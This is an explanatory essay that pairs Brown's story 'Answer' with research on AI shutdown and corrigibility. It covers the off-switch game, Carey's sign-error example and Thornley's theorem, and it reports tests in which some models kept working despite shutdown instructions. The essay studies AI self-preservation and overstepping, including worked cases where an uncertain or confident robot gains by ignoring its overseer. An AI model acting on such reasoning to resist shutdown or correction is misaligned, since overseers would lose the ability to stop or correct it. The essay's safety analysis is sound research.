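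Cutting the power could also be harder than Oliver supposed. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) considers what would happen if the United States government tried to cut the electricity to an AI system it had decided was out of its operator's control. The paper concludes that neither federal nor state officials could legally do this fast enough. Officials might also struggle to work out where the system was running. Data centres have their own backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their connection to the grid. It is installed to protect against ordinary power cuts, but it would also keep them running through a deliberate one.

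It may still be possible to stop such a system. Colgan and colleagues mainly considered a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware and a company that refuses to act. A cooperative company could presumably shut the system down itself. Otherwise, the realistic route would be through the courts, and cutting power from the grid would be "at best a weak backstop". Colgan and colleagues also complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

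Who decides to use the switch is still a real problem, and Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* treats it as part of designing an emergency stop. Dwar Ev consults nobody, but in practice rival companies and governments would control the switches, and each would have reasons to wait for somebody else to act. Hale's *UK government rejects calls for an AI 'kill switch'* (2026) quotes one such reason in its headline, that Britain would still be "steamrolled" by superintelligences built in the United States.

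People may also come to depend on a system too much to want to turn it off. Wiener thought this a more serious danger than rebellion. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, he dismissed a robot takeover as science fiction unless people decided to leave everything to the machines out of laziness or cowardice. If machines became smarter than people, he said, that would be suicide, not assassination. Silfer makes the same point in a joke about smartphones. Their supposed owners keep them charged, updated and always on, so an impartial observer might conclude that the phones were in charge.

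AI developers already show small signs of this kind of dependence. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, but its staff use it and another of the company's models "heavily" for programming and other work, according to Axios. They could presumably manage without it, though they would work more slowly. Switching off would be much more disruptive for a hospital or a power grid that had come to rely on such a system, and the people in charge might put off the decision even after noticing something wrong. Dwar Ev has no such reason to hesitate, because the joined machine has been running for less than a minute and nobody needs it yet.

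## Why a machine might resist being switched off

Brown never explains why the joined machine prevents anyone from switching it off. Readers tend to assume a human motive, such as fear of death or love of power, and then reasonably object that a computer has no cause to feel either. Writers on AI safety argue instead that having a job to do is enough to give a machine a reason to resist, even if it has no feelings about its own survival.

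### Staying on as a means to an end

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that a machine with a harmless goal can still do harm, because almost any goal gives it reasons to do certain other things, such as protect itself. He called these tendencies "drives". They come from pursuing a goal effectively, not from programmed instincts, and he expected them in any sufficiently advanced AI unless its designers deliberately counteracted them.

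Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, summarized the argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The line appears in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which he co-wrote. A robot sent for coffee may not care whether it exists, but if someone switches it off on the way, the coffee never arrives. A robot that plans ahead therefore has an instrumental reason to prevent the shutdown, meaning a reason to want one thing because it helps with another.

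The joined machine's job is to answer questions, and it has answered only one when Dwar Ev leaps for the switch. If he opened the circuit, it could never answer another as a single machine. So a machine whose only goal was to answer questions would have a reason to stop him. It would have much the same reason if its job were curing diseases or counting stars, which is why the ending makes sense.

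Some people reply that a machine won't resist shutdown unless someone programs it to preserve itself. The coffee example is a fairly good answer to that. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) makes the subtler objection that a machine may have several goals at once. A robot that wants to fetch coffee and also to respect people's wishes might stop when told to, even if that meant not getting the coffee. The general argument doesn't settle which goal would weigh more. Thorstad adds that a catastrophe would thwart many of the goals a machine might have, so a machine about to cause one could have its own reasons to let people stop it.

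I think a machine has an instrumental reason to resist being switched off, but other reasons can outweigh it. Brown's machine evidently gave Dwar Ev's wishes very little weight.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a small mathematical game to work out when a machine would let people stop it. The players are a robot and a person. The robot has a plan whose value to the person is U, which is positive if the plan would help and negative if it would do harm. The robot wants whatever is best for the person, but it isn't sure what U is and has only a view of which values are likely. It moves first and can do one of three things:

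- It can act at once without asking, for instance by disabling its off-switch. This is worth E[U], the average of the possible values of U, weighted by how likely each one is.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means announcing the plan and waiting while the person either allows it or switches the robot off.

If the person always judges correctly, good plans go ahead and bad ones don't, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. That can't be less than E[U] or 0. A robot with such a person therefore never has a reason to disable its switch, and it does strictly better by deferring whenever it thinks both help and harm are possible.

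Suppose the robot gives its plan a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20, which is 7. Deferring is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0, which is 9. Deferring is worth 2 more because the person would prevent a loss of 20 one time in ten.

Real people make mistakes. If the person judges wrongly with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, deferring is worth 0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e, or 9 − 11e. This falls below 7 when e exceeds 2/11, about 18%, and the robot then serves the person better by ignoring them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which clearly should not offer the toddler an off switch. In their own calculations, mistakes become less likely as the stakes rise, which is a more favorable assumption about people than the fixed error rate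 used here.

This paper also mentions lightning, which it contrasts with a person's decision. A bolt that disables a robot gives no information about whether the robot's plan was good, but a sensible person who reaches for the switch has probably noticed something wrong. The robot has a reason to defer only because the person's decision carries that information. If the person in the example decided by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth only 3.5, half as much as acting at once.

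### A machine that is already certain

If the robot is certain that U is +10, acting is worth 10, and so is deferring to someone who never makes mistakes, so deferring gains nothing. If there is any chance that the person will wrongly stop the plan, deferring is worse. The change is gradual, as the same example shows if the possible values stay at +10 and −20 and only the robot's confidence rises.

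| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 9 | About 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | About 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | About 0.2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | Any error at all |

At 99.9% confidence, a person who is right ninety-nine times in a hundred is no longer reliable enough for the robot to defer to.

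The joined machine has all the knowledge of all the galaxies. If that knowledge makes it certain what its plans would do and how much people would like the results, it can learn nothing from seeing Dwar Ev leap for the switch. It might also judge him fairly likely to be wrong, since he is frightened and has had about a second to think. In this game, even a machine devoted to human welfare would then have no reason to let him reach the switch.

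Even a machine that knew every recorded fact could be unsure how much people would like its plans, because people disagree about what they want and change their minds. Designers could try to preserve that doubt, but they can't simply make the machine as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies becomes less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

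A machine can also be less willing to defer when it knows things the person doesn't, even without certainty. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models an AI that may have information the person lacks. Even when the person is perfectly rational and the AI is trying to help, the AI's best strategy is sometimes to avoid shutdown, because a rational person who is missing a fact can still stop a good plan. Letting the two communicate never makes the expected result worse, but limited communication can, surprisingly, make the AI defer less. In "Answer", the gap in knowledge between the joined machine and Dwar Ev is about as large as possible.

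### A machine with the wrong goal

All of this assumes a robot that wants what is good for the person, and nothing in Brown's story suggests that anyone gave the joined machine such a goal. Even designers who try to do so may get it wrong. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, works through what happens when they do. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general approach behind the off-switch game, in which a machine learns what a person wants by watching what they do.)

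In Carey's example, a risky plan is worth 2 to the person in half of all cases and −50 in the other half, while a safe alternative is always worth 1. One machine in ten has a plus sign in its goal where there should be a minus, so it values the disastrous outcome at +54. Such a machine chooses the risky plan whatever the person recommends and ignores a later order to shut down. The disaster therefore happens one time in twenty, which lowers the average outcome by 2.5, more than the 2 that the plan can add at best.

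The obvious remedy is a separate piece of code that carries out the shutdown order whatever the rest of the machine calculates. In Carey's example this works, and the person can expect to gain 0.9. But a faulty machine will avoid situations in which people can give the order, if it can. Designers could offer it a large reward for shutting down, but then a sound machine would shut down too and do no work. They could instead make the reward equal to the reward the machine expects from continuing to run, an approach known as utility indifference. That works only until the machine finds some small benefit in dismantling the shutdown button, perhaps by using its parts for something else.

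Carey argues that people need an off-switch precisely when other precautions have failed. But the proof that an uncertain machine will defer assumes the machine has a sound model of what people want, which requires some of those precautions to have worked. This seems to me the most serious weakness of the off-switch game as a safety proposal, though it doesn't invalidate the mathematics.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate over whether this disobedience is "a feature" or "a bug". The toddler's car shows why someone might call it a feature, since a machine that obeys every mistaken order isn't much help. But disobedience helps only when the machine is right about who made the mistake, and a machine with a sign error in its goal will be just as confident that it is right as a machine without one.

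### Why corrigibility is hard to specify

If designers can't depend on good intentions or uncertainty, they might aim directly for a machine that lets people correct it. The AI researcher Nate Soares and colleagues called this property corrigibility in a 2015 paper. By Thorstad's account of their definition, a corrigible machine tolerates attempts to alter it or turn it off, or even helps with them. It doesn't deceive its programmers, it tends to repair broken safety measures, and it preserves people's ability to correct it as it develops. Brown's machine falls far short on repairs, since its switch ends up fused shut.

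Much of the later work concerns a narrower "shutdown problem". *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out three requirements. People must be able to turn the machine off safely, the machine must neither block nor trigger the shutdown mechanism, and it must otherwise do its job well. A machine that did nothing would meet the first two requirements, so the third makes the problem difficult.

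In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem about why it is hard to build a useful machine that doesn't interfere with its own shutdown. The machine in the theorem can leave its shutdown button alone, or make it more or less likely that someone presses it. Given six assumptions, the machine will reliably try to prevent the press if it expects a better outcome with the button unpressed, and try to cause the press if it expects a better outcome with the button pressed. It will leave the button alone only if it has no preference, and a machine that is good at its job will usually have one.

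Thorstad accepts the proof but questions how much it tells us about real machines. One of its six assumptions is that the machine cares about what happens later but not about whether it has interfered with the button. Thorstad compares this with a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it, but drops it when asked. A machine could similarly prefer to keep working in general but prefer to stop when told to. The comparison is good, but it describes the behaviour designers want without explaining how to produce it, and dogs have had thousands of years of breeding.

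The technical results since then are mixed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can make a machine that maximizes it meet all of Soares's criteria across a broad class of situations, in which the machine can either shut down and earn nothing more or rewire itself to receive more than twice the highest normal reward forever. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) is more encouraging. It offers a way to convert any goal into a version that accepts shutdown without seeking it, with an extension to cover new machines that the first one builds. Thornley has proposed a machine that compares only futures of equal length and so has no reason to give anything up for a longer one. *Corrigibility Transformation* argues that this can make the machine perform worse and doesn't guarantee corrigibility.

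Lower performance is a recurring drawback. Thorstad calls it a "safety tax" and thinks people should find out how much real systems resist shutdown before deciding whether to accept the lower performance.

The evidence so far is limited. In recent tests, some leading models kept working at a task after a warning that continuing would trigger their shutdown, sometimes despite an instruction to allow it, though most models usually complied. Researchers disagree about whether this is self-preservation or just persistence at a task. Thorstad favors persistence, since the testers had told the models to finish the task and gave them no reason to think the shutdown was more than an interruption. A team at Google DeepMind found that the resistance disappeared when it told models exactly how to comply. It also disappeared when the team told them they were about to be wiped and replaced by a more capable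 system, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to survive.

The two explanations are more similar than they sound, because Russell's coffee robot also resists only to finish its task. A clear instruction was enough to stop the behaviour in the DeepMind tests, which matters more than the difference between the explanations. Thorstad complains that the main study used a single task in which no significant harm was possible. *ShutdownMod* (2026) proposes turning any record of a model's work into a shutdown test, which should at least let researchers try a wider range of tasks.

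### What Microsoft asks of its models

Some developers have begun to require in their rules that models accept shutdown. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models and opened it to public consultation (Microsoft AI, *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*). According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft requires models to accept shutdown and puts human control ahead of finishing a task. If a model can complete a task only by working around the rules, it must fail at the task. This requirement would directly address the case of the coffee robot, if training can produce a model that follows it. Microsoft had not yet trained a model on the draft, which, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, is meant to guide development from 2027.

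The following month Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called for an "emergency brake" that would always let an authorized person pause a model or shut it down mid-task. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he compared models to powerful insiders at a company, who can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control without being malicious. He wanted the controls on what a model can access and do to be outside the model. Such controls don't depend on the model's goals or on how well its training went, but they only work if the model can't reach them, and the computer in "Answer" could reach Dwar Ev's switch.
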